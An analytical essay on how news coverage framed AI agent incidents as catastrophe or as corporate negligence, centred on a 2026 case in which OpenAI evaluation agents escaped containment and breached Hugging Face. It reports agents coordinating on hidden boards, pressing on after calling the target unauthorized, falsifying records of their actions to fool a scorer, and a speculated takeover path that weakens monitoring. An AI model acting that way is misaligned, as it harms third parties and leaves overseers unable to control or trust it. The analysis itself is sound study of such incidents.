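# How reporting on AI agent incidents shapes public debate: catastrophe framings and corporate negligence framings

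## Two ways of describing harm done by an AI system

Companies now give tasks to AI systems that work through many steps on their own, and some of these systems have done harm that nobody ordered. People who report or argue about such incidents mostly describe them in one of two ways. The catastrophe framing presents an incident as evidence that AI may escape human control, possibly leading to disaster or extinction. Under the negligence framing, the same incident happened because a company failed to take precautions it could and should have taken. Researchers and campaigners argue over which framing to use because they suspect it affects whom the public blames and what governments do in response.

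### Agents and incidents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction at each step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, mentions agents creating files, acting on websites and delegating work to other agents. Most current agents are built around a language model, the kind of program that also runs chatbots. Ordinary code gives the model instructions and passes its outputs to tools such as a web browser or a bank account.

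A chatbot's wrong answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent acts, reads the result and acts again, so an incident report has to follow every step, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a small case from 2024 in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes and the computer became unusable.

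An agent incident is a real event in which an AI agent did something harmful or forbidden that its operator had not ordered. Ezell and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any event in which the use of an agent leads to harm, such as when a person tells an agent to write fraudulent emails. Blame is fairly clear in that case, but it is harder to assign when no one ordered the harm.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions of an incident and finds that they disagree on whether an event has to hurt anyone before it counts. The European Union's AI Act counts only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, falls in between. It treats loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if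 it causes death or bodily injury, but a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can qualify before anyone is harmed. This disagreement matters for the two framings because the catastrophe framing depends on judging an event by what might have happened. An agent that breaks into a computer and does little damage has caused a minor incident if only actual harm counts, but the incident could be a major one if judged by what the agent might have done.

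Reports of incidents also use two technical terms, misalignment and loss of control. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues define it as a propensity, or standing tendency, so a single bad act does not establish it. The agent may have misread an instruction or received false information from a tool. Loss of control is a situation in which the people running an AI system cannot direct or stop what it does. Bengio and colleagues define a full loss-of-control scenario more narrowly, as one in which systems are outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. The press uses the term more loosely. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers applied it to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the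 immediate consequences were limited.

An incident usually has several causes. Ezell and colleagues borrow a method from aviation safety and treat an incident as the end of a chain. Developers' choices in training and design predispose an agent to certain failures. Conditions at the time of use, such as more access than the agent needs or a web page with hidden instructions, then trigger a failure. The agent's own error in understanding or deciding comes last, closest to the harm, but it arises from the earlier links. A reporter who looks only at that error will have a story about an AI that did wrong, while one who traces the earlier causes will find engineers and managers.

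### The four parts of a frame

Framing means selecting and stressing some parts of an event so that a certain cause, judgment and remedy seem to follow. In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman gave frames four functions: they define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, "atheistic aggression" was the moral charge against them, and American support for the other side was the remedy. Scholars have never settled on one definition of framing, as de Vreese and Lecheler point out in *Framing Theory*, and some describe a frame as a central story line that gives events their meaning. Entman's definition is practical because one can check a text for each of the four functions.

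| Function | Catastrophe framing | Negligence framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI systems may escape human control, and this incident is an early, mild case | A company's system harmed someone |
| Cause | Goals or abilities in the system that its makers do not fully understand or direct | Decisions by managers and engineers, such as giving the agent too much access |
| Judgment | Building ever stronger systems is reckless, whoever does it | This company fell short of reasonable care |
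| Remedy | Slow or stop the most advanced development until people can control it | Investigate the company, make it pay, and require better precautions |

Few texts fill every row, and Entman did not expect them to. The full headline of The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) adds "Have we lost control?", which presents a problem and hints at a cause but leaves the remedy open. On the other side, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on the second row in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They object to using the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" to describe the Hugging Face incident, and they warn that investigators who study the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions may end up preparing the company's defence.

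Entman thought that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. To illustrate the power of wording, he cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as letting 400 die, 22 percent chose it. Rival accounts of an AI incident, unlike these two descriptions, usually select different facts, so a reader who changes their mind between them may be responding sensibly to new information. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers.

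### One event in two sentences

Suppose a freight company sets an AI agent to clear a backlog of unpaid invoices. The instructions forbid it to enter other firms' systems. On Saturday the agent finds a customer's password that someone left in a shared folder, logs in to the customer's payment system and pays the freight company £40,000 for invoices that the customer disputes. A monitoring program raises an alert within minutes, but the company has nobody on duty until Monday, when an engineer switches the agent off and the company returns the money.

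In the catastrophe framing:

> Against its instructions, an AI agent found a password, broke into another company's payment system and took £40,000.

In the negligence framing:

> A freight company left a customer's password where its software could use it and let an alarm go unanswered for two days, and the customer lost £40,000.

Both sentences are accurate but incomplete. The first omits the shared folder, the unanswered alert and the freight company. The second omits that the instructions forbade the break-in and that the agent got from a pile of invoices to somebody else's payment system without anyone suggesting the route. Its phrase "its software" could refer to any program. Neither sentence mentions that the engineer switched the agent off without difficulty and that the customer got the money back. Those two facts weaken the catastrophe framing, since people could still control the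 agent on Monday morning, and they also make the company's lapse look less harmful.

A reporter could fit all of this into a paragraph, but a headline has room for perhaps one of the sentences. Including the omitted facts later in the article may not correct the imbalance. Entman argued that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still let one frame dominate, because a few scattered contrary facts do not give readers a second interpretation.

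### Size of danger and fault

The two framings compete for space, but a person can accept both, because the catastrophe framing mainly concerns how large the danger is and the negligence framing mainly concerns who is at fault. Someone might think the freight company was careless and also that a much stronger agent with the same habits could do something irreversible. Another person might share that fear but not blame the company, reasoning that nobody yet knows how to make agents respect a prohibition every time. A security engineer might see only a poorly protected password. Others might reject both framings and call the incident a freak accident that cost little.

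Several writers have expressed concern about both the extreme dangers of AI and the harm it already does. In 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, cited a working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon". In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommended spending most time and energy on more urgent risks, but insisted that policymakers understand the existential one.

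The main disagreement is over cause, which people inside the industry also find hard to assign. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports on 57 interviews with AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023, in which assigning responsibility for AI's effects on society was one of the participants' main difficulties. One participant, a salesman, described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody fully accountable for the whole. Some participants blamed the developers, but the most common answer was to blame the data. The interviews mostly concerned issues such as bias and took place before the incidents of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how anyone judges a break-in. They do suggest that technical knowledge alone will not settle who or what belongs in the "cause" row.

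### Where the two framings come from

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the best-known recent expression of the fear of uncontrollable machines. The one-sentence statement called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Extinction is the extreme case of existential risk, the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses control of its future. In terms of Entman's four functions, the statement defines a problem and gives the outline of a remedy. It identifies no cause beyond "AI" and blames nobody, so the head of an AI company could sign it without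 admitting to anything. The press release added that the harms people already suffer from AI also need attention.

The other view comes from researchers on AI ethics and accountability, who had begun to object two months earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper critical of language models, whose authors rejected this use of their work. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributed the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors and then chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their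 research* that the letter promoted a narrative that suited the institute's supporters.

The extinction statement drew sharper replies. Emily Bender, a linguist who also co-wrote the paper, wrote the same day that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract people from their own practices, including data theft and heavy energy use, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) challenged the signatories' sincerity, arguing that the industry leaders among them should shut their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. But the Center for AI Safety had spoken of "advanced, future AI systems", and a signatory could fear those without thinking the data centres of 2023 were deadly.

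Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made the commercial version of the charge. It argued that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race to build one, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation, while company executives come to dominate the debate. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) replied that such critics wanted to set the question of existential risk aside or push it into the distant future.

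By the end of 2023, the charge that extinction talk serves commercial interests was familiar. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), first published that December, lists ways that such talk may benefit AI companies. It advertises the technology as powerful and helps with recruitment and investment. It can also lead to burdensome rules that large companies survive but small competitors do not. Media companies gain too, since dramatic stories bring in readers.

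Some of these benefits are hard to reconcile, since *Nature* expected weaker regulation and heavy red tape is the opposite. Bristow and colleagues partly resolve this by suggesting that a company can call for rules on hypothetical future systems and so escape rules on the products it already sells. They do not measure how much any company gained, and they list whether companies benefit as a point on which people disagree. Even a proven benefit would be little evidence about the danger, since a warning can be both profitable and true. Experimenters have since tested the separate question of whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

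Bristow and colleagues mainly aimed to show that the quarrel between two camps, which they labelled Ethics and Alignment, rested on stereotypes. They found that both camps believe technology companies usually fail to take ethics and responsibility seriously. The camps still differed over how much choice developers have. According to the stereotypes, Ethics holds developers responsible for what they build, while Alignment believes that competition and geopolitics partly determine the outcome.

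In 2023 one could still separate the two sides by whether they focused on future extinction or on biased and exploitative systems in the present. An agent incident doesn't fit this division, because it is a present harm of a kind that people worried about loss of control had predicted. The older criticism's suspicion of vocabulary applies most easily to these incidents. Bristow and colleagues had already noted that "misalignment" can be a euphemism, for example when someone loses a job because of a biased automated decision. Three years later, Nguyen and colleagues make a similar complaint about the word when the harm is a break-in and the people choosing the words include the company whose models did it.

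## From company statement to headline: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the second week of July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's computers. Over the next six weeks, the public learned what had happened, first from Hugging Face, then from OpenAI, and later from reporters and outside investigators. The first big wave of headlines came when reporters had little to work from except OpenAI's statement.

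### The days before the admission

The test was ExploitGym, a public set of tasks that measures how well AI systems can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacks, to measure the most they could do. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a research model that OpenAI had not released. Many agents can run on one model at the same time, each with its own task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later investigated the case for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they reported that the experiments OpenAI started on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents.

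Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. That evening one of them started a message board inside an internal service that supplied software to the test machines, and other agents found it. On 10 July an agent came across working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Agents broke into Hugging Face the next day. Their activity on the message board dropped off late on 13 July. The public knew nothing about this, and OpenAI had not yet noticed that its agents had attacked another company.

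On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public, and it had informed law enforcement. Its log of the attack held more than 17,000 events. The company did not know who was responsible or which language model the attacker had used, but it described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

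Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to describe the AI as carrying out the breach, five days before OpenAI said anything. However, it still assumed that someone was behind the AI, and wrote of "the attacker's agents". The headline of Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, already left out the attacker.

When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so they switched to a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. The company advised other defenders to have such a model ready. This advice may be sound, but it also serves the company's commercial interests, because its business is built on hosting open models.

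### OpenAI's statement of 21 July

OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. No law required it to disclose the incident, as Booth reported, so the company could choose how much to reveal. OpenAI (2026) titled its statement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The title presents the two companies as partners in addressing the incident but doesn't say who caused it.

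In the body of the statement, OpenAI attributed nearly every action to the models. They "identified and chained vulnerabilities", used a great deal of computing power looking for a way onto the internet and were "hyperfocused" on the test. The statement also covers OpenAI's own choices, but often without saying who made them, as in "These deployment safeguards were intentionally not enabled during this evaluation." Elsewhere, OpenAI wrote that "we" run the test without the filters used in its products, and it promised better monitoring. A careful reader could have put together a negligence story from the statement alone.

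OpenAI's statement framed the incident differently. It covered three of Entman's four functions of a frame: the problem was that AI models had become very good at hacking, the cause was that safeguards had not kept pace, and the remedy was stronger safeguards and wider use of OpenAI's models by security teams, whom the company invited to apply for access. OpenAI made no moral judgment of its own conduct, which would have been the fourth function, and did not apologise. Hugging Face had apologised to its users on 16 July for any disruption.

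The statement also gave no dates for the escape, the break-in or OpenAI's discovery of either. It said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could easily give the impression that the company had noticed the activity as it happened. The same day, Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, a Fortune article, that OpenAI had detected the attack and contacted Hugging Face, which had already contained it. Their article does not suggest a delay of about a week, because OpenAI had not mentioned one.

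Some people immediately objected to the wording of OpenAI's announcement. Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'* quoted Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, who called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models and "not what OpenAI just did". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared OpenAI to a chemical company announcing that a particularly potent product had eaten through its container, and argued that nobody would marvel at the chemical. DAIR and the institute had been at odds over the 2023 pause letter, but people from both now made much the same complaint about OpenAI's press statement.

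Others noticed that the statement flattered both companies. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, wrote that OpenAI got to show off a frightening capability "while playing the responsible adult who contained it", and Hugging Face got to champion open collaboration. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* quoted her alongside security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who thought the announcement was mainly publicity, though also an admission.

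### The headlines

Several large outlets reported that OpenAI had said its AI went "rogue", a word that does not appear in the company's statement. The attribution is in the headlines of BBC News' *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack* (2026) and Deutsche Welle's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), and in the lead of Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026). Scientific American presented it as an admission in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, which also described how the agent "ran amok". The Hill reported in its lead, which the computer scientist Cal Newport quoted on his blog, that Washington was "on high alert" after OpenAI "revealed that some of its AI agents went rogue".

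"Rogue" is defensible shorthand for agents doing something harmful that nobody ordered. But it also suggests rebellion, and OpenAI had described nearly the opposite, models so fixed on their assigned test that they ignored everything else. The press's paraphrase affected the argument that followed. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI was in effect saying "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame". He had a fair point about the grammar of OpenAI's statement, but the press had introduced the word "rogue".

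Some outlets used plainer headlines, such as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), published on the first day, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) went to the opposite extreme from "rogue". Its first sentence reports OpenAI as saying that the models "inadvertently" hacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI's statement contains neither that word nor "rogue". Within two days, different outlets had presented OpenAI as admitting to a rebellion by its models or to an accident. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *The Hugging Face Incident*, gave readers both OpenAI's statement and the BBC's article, which it called "more evocatively-titled".

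Articles often quoted experts who disagreed with the headline. Scientific American used "went rogue" in its headline, but its article quoted the Oxford engineering professor Philip Torr, who said the model "wasn't malicious; it was just doing what it was optimized to do". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who said the system "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal" it had been set. Nolan also reported that OpenAI had switched off safety limits on purpose and could still identify the model and control access to it. These quotes and details fit poorly with the headlines, which were all that many people would have seen. This resembles the situation Entman described, in which contrary facts are present but scattered.

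The Associated Press, whose stories many other outlets reprint, framed the incident in more than one way. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran one AP explainer as *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, a headline that makes OpenAI the subject and uses a verb, "blamed", that invites suspicion. Below a subheading about experts who thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology, the social scientist Hannes Cools said that switching off safeguards is "a human decision". The security researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer then called the hack the highest level of autonomy yet seen in such an operation. Another AP story, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), opened with science fiction and quoted Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. John Thickstun of Cornell, cited further down, said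 that investors read OpenAI's stories of danger as stories of power.

By the end of the week, OpenAI was more often the grammatical subject of headlines. Booth's article in TIME was about how OpenAI "lost control". On 25 July, Reuters published *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), a headline that presents the company as negligent and the agent as rogue.

| Article | Who acts in the headline | "Rogue" in the headline | Outside experts quoted |
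|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Forlini, Fortune, 21 July | AI models "secretly broke out" | No, but the text mentions the risk of models "going rogue" | Roman Yampolskiy |
| Scientific American, 22 July | The agent "went rogue" | Yes | Philip Torr |
| Fatimah, Deutsche Welle, 22 July | The AI model "went rogue and hacked" | Yes | None |
| Nolan, Fortune, 22 July | The models "went rogue and hacked" | Yes | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yoshua Bengio |
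| AP explainer in The Philadelphia Inquirer, same week | OpenAI "blamed" its models | Yes | Hannes Cools, Colin Shea-Blymyer |
| Ortutay and colleagues, AP, same week | AI models "broke free" | Yes | Nate Soares, Zahra Timsah, John Thickstun, Yoshua Bengio |
| Booth, TIME, 24 July | OpenAI "lost control" | No | Marius Hobbhahn, Heidy Khlaaf, Peter Wildeford, Mackenzie Arnold, Zack Korman |
| Reuters, 25 July | OpenAI "failed to detect" | Yes | Marley Smith, Jeffrey Ladish |

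Stories that made the company the subject were not always about negligence. An AP piece that Fortune (2026) ran on 26 July began "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us", a reference to the director of *The Terminator*. The next sentence described OpenAI, not its models, as breaking out of "its test corral" and hacking Hugging Face. The piece then compared the incident to Skynet, the film's AI system that starts a nuclear war. The Wall Street Journal's phrase "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares", which Newport also quoted, names no culprit. A sentence's subject and the size of the danger it describes can vary separately, which matters for experiments on how agentive wording, the grammar that makes the AI the doer, affects blame.

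Straight Arrow concluded that national media had mostly adopted the press release's framing, citing a CNBC headline about OpenAI models that "broke out of training environment" and an ABC7 headline about technology that "acted on its own". Two headlines are too few to support a claim about the national media, and the articles in the table suggest that coverage was more mixed. Like OpenAI, reporters described the models as the main actors, but they added a more alarming word and usually spoke to someone who disputed it.

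### Second looks at "rogue"

Some outlets soon revised their language. AP's explainer changed between the version in The Philadelphia Inquirer and the one NPR published on 23 July as *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The earlier version said the models had caused problems "without human direction", which the later one changed to "with little human direction". The later version also added that OpenAI's instructions had called for "complex attack paths". These small edits make it clearer that someone had given the agents a task, though another sentence in the same article still said the AI had reached the internet "without human direction".

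Scientific American published a second article, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, which reported that headlines had used "rogue", a word that suggests the agent "rebelled or became malicious", and that experts found the reality more complicated. The article did not mention that one of those headlines was the magazine's own. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected both of the earlier story's expressions: "Was this really running amok? No." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

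Live Science published an article titled *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*. In it, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley attributed the failure to the people who had designed the test, relaxed the controls and underestimated the model. Yet the article also explained that the models "simply wanted to find out more information". Verbs like "wanted" are hard to avoid when writing about agents at any length, even in an article meant to correct the "rogue" framing.

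The word "rogue" still appeared in later coverage. In a PBS interview, William Brangham asked how to prevent "rogue agents", conceded that this was "not necessarily an appropriate term", and used it again in the same question.

None of these pieces was a formal correction, and it is not clear that one was due, because the disputed word was an interpretation that informed people could defend, as Hobbhahn's answer shows. The attribution to OpenAI was more clearly wrong, but neither Scientific American's second article nor Live Science's pointed it out.

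### What OpenAI had left out

On 25 July, Reuters published the missing dates. Its sources said an agent had tried to leave the test environment around 9 July, and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said the break-in happened between 11 and 13 July. According to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke about the hack on or around 20 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI.

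OpenAI's spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. A month later the company published a timeline that matches Reuters' account on the main points. It lists a security alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and the link to Hugging Face on 20 July.

Other reporting that week also concerned the company's conduct. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default. Newport cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" after early tests showed weak safeguards. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but they gave readers a reason to ask about management, which the statement of 21 July had not done.

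In late July Hugging Face released a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI had first called the unreleased model "pre-release", which sounded like a coming product, but now described it as an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services, which led to a new Axios headline, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Dubach argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not failures in themselves if the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew and when.

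At a security conference in early August, OpenAI disclosed that the incident had begun inside its own network. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), agents had been trading notes and information about security flaws on an internal service, and in early July they overloaded it and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and found that agents had compromised the service. Both the outage and the compromise happened before the attack on Hugging Face.

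OpenAI published its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Its timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent in training left the first note for other agents. An agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance. They had the service rebuilt, which unintentionally wiped the agents' message board, and the hacking tests resumed. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents broke back into OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. The break-ins at OpenAI were still going on the day Hugging Face published its disclosure.

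This account supported both framings. OpenAI now called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed", which was much closer to the catastrophe framing than its language in July. It also admitted that part of the company had seen the behaviour about six weeks before the attack, which is probably the strongest single fact for the negligence framing. Axios put the missed warning in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, kept the phrase "rogue AI" and promised readers an account of what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

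### METR's investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published their findings on the same day. They had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of agents' work. They took no payment from OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

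Most July reports had referred to "the agent" or "two models", so the number of agents came as a surprise. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described the scope as "much larger than previously believed". That is true of the number of agents, but the damage to Hugging Face was no greater than previously believed, and on 16 July the company had already described a "swarm" of tens of thousands of automated actions. The Examiner also reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face for six days, which is about how long the message board was active within the period METR studied. The break-in took up roughly the last three of those days.

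METR's findings also weakened an explanation that almost everyone had repeated. In July OpenAI had written that the models broke in to get test solutions, and Shea-Blymyer had compared this to a student going to "the teacher's house" to steal the answer key. Booth reported that the stolen information had helped the models score higher. According to Wijk and colleagues, many of the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them, and they seemed to attack mainly to learn how that scorer worked. In its August account, OpenAI still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver, but agrees that many agents kept attacking after they had the right answer. The attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

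So many agents kept going partly for a mundane reason, which is that they were working on tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the 898 in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from that group. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the agents who looked for ways to cheat were usually ones that "had unintentionally been given an impossible task". That wording leaves out who gave them the tasks, which was somebody at OpenAI or somebody who built the test. Elsewhere in the report, agents express "great excitement", volunteer for risky experiments and pressure their peers. The investigators had transcripts to back up such descriptions. Still, the report is the most independent account of the incident, and like OpenAI's first statement it uses vivid verbs for the agents' actions far more than for the staff's.

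The reason is partly the inquiry's scope. The investigators concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and did not examine the earlier episodes in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it commented on drafts, after which the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone. They disclosed these terms and stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. An inquiry with this scope could explain a lot about why agents joined an attack, but very little about why nobody at OpenAI stopped them. Nguyen and colleagues had warned about inquiries of this kind.

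The transcripts also contain evidence that people who distrust the negligence framing can use. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Many first wrote, in the reasoning that OpenAI records, that the target was outside their task. One noted, "This is arguably unauthorized", before carrying on. The experts who told reporters in July that the system had merely followed its instructions had not seen this evidence, which became part of the dispute over what the incident showed.

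### Other escapes, other companies

In April 2026, before OpenAI reported its escape, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had got out of a closed test environment and emailed a researcher. Three of the articles about Hugging Face mentioned the case as background. Nolan reported that the model had been told to try to break out. Kahn and Forlini left that out and wrote that Mythos had "escaped a sandbox". Booth also omitted it, but included the detail that the researcher was having lunch in a park when the email arrived. Leaving out the instruction makes a test that the model passed look like an escape it attempted on its own.

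Anthropic reported a more serious case that summer. It began disclosing its own incidents at the end of July, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that the company had called for better security across the industry. This is a third explanation, which places the cause in industry-wide security rather than in the AI or any one company.

Anthropic's fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, described four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration, an ordinary human error, had given them a live internet connection. Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the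 models to hide what they had done. The company thus gave both human error and model misalignment as causes, one from each framing, and did not use either to excuse the other.

Headlines about the remaining companies returned to the earlier pattern. In August, CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Both headlines present the AI as the hacker and mention the company only as its maker or owner.

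## The dispute over what the incident showed

By September 2026, people who had read the same reports still disagreed about what the attack on Hugging Face showed. AI safety researchers worried mostly about how the agents had behaved, and security practitioners about how badly OpenAI had guarded them. Other observers suspected that OpenAI was advertising its models. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, looked for common ground between the safety and security camps. The sides disagreed about which causes of the break-in would matter in future incidents, though few people on any side denied that it had happened.

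### A failure of alignment

Many safety researchers saw the attack as a failure of alignment and expected such failures to get worse as agents improved. Some were already worried before the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, had published an essay called "Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me" in April, three months before the break-in.

Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack with Greenblatt, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that companies would fight a "losing battle" if they only made their test environments more secure. They can fix the holes they know about, she says, but in six months they will be testing more capable agents, which will "try their hardest to find holes in your security" if they have the same motives. Her argument assumes that the motives will persist and that agents will get better at breaking out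 faster than companies get better at containing them. The transcripts are good evidence of the agents' motives in July, but they can't show how fast agents or containment will improve.

The transcripts also contained behaviour that nobody had reported in July. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents cheat. Whenever agents gave a reason for falsifying records, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. That is less sinister than a plot against OpenAI's staff, but the false entries could still mislead people who read them.

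In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Casey Newton's Platformer column *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quoted her as writing that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She imagined agents setting up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, recruiting newer models and weakening the company's monitoring. This would require another jump in how ambitiously and deceptively agents work together, along with the rapid progress in ability that she expects. There is no way to measure how close an incident comes to a takeover, so the figure mostly reflects how alarmed a well-informed investigator was.

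The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought the findings matched "exactly what has been predicted" by people who fear misaligned AI, so closely that readers would have found them too neat as fiction. But any security engineer could also have predicted that a badly guarded hacking agent would get out, which makes the escape weaker evidence for Mowshowitz's side. The cooperation and the falsified records are better evidence, since ordinary security thinking gave little reason to expect them.

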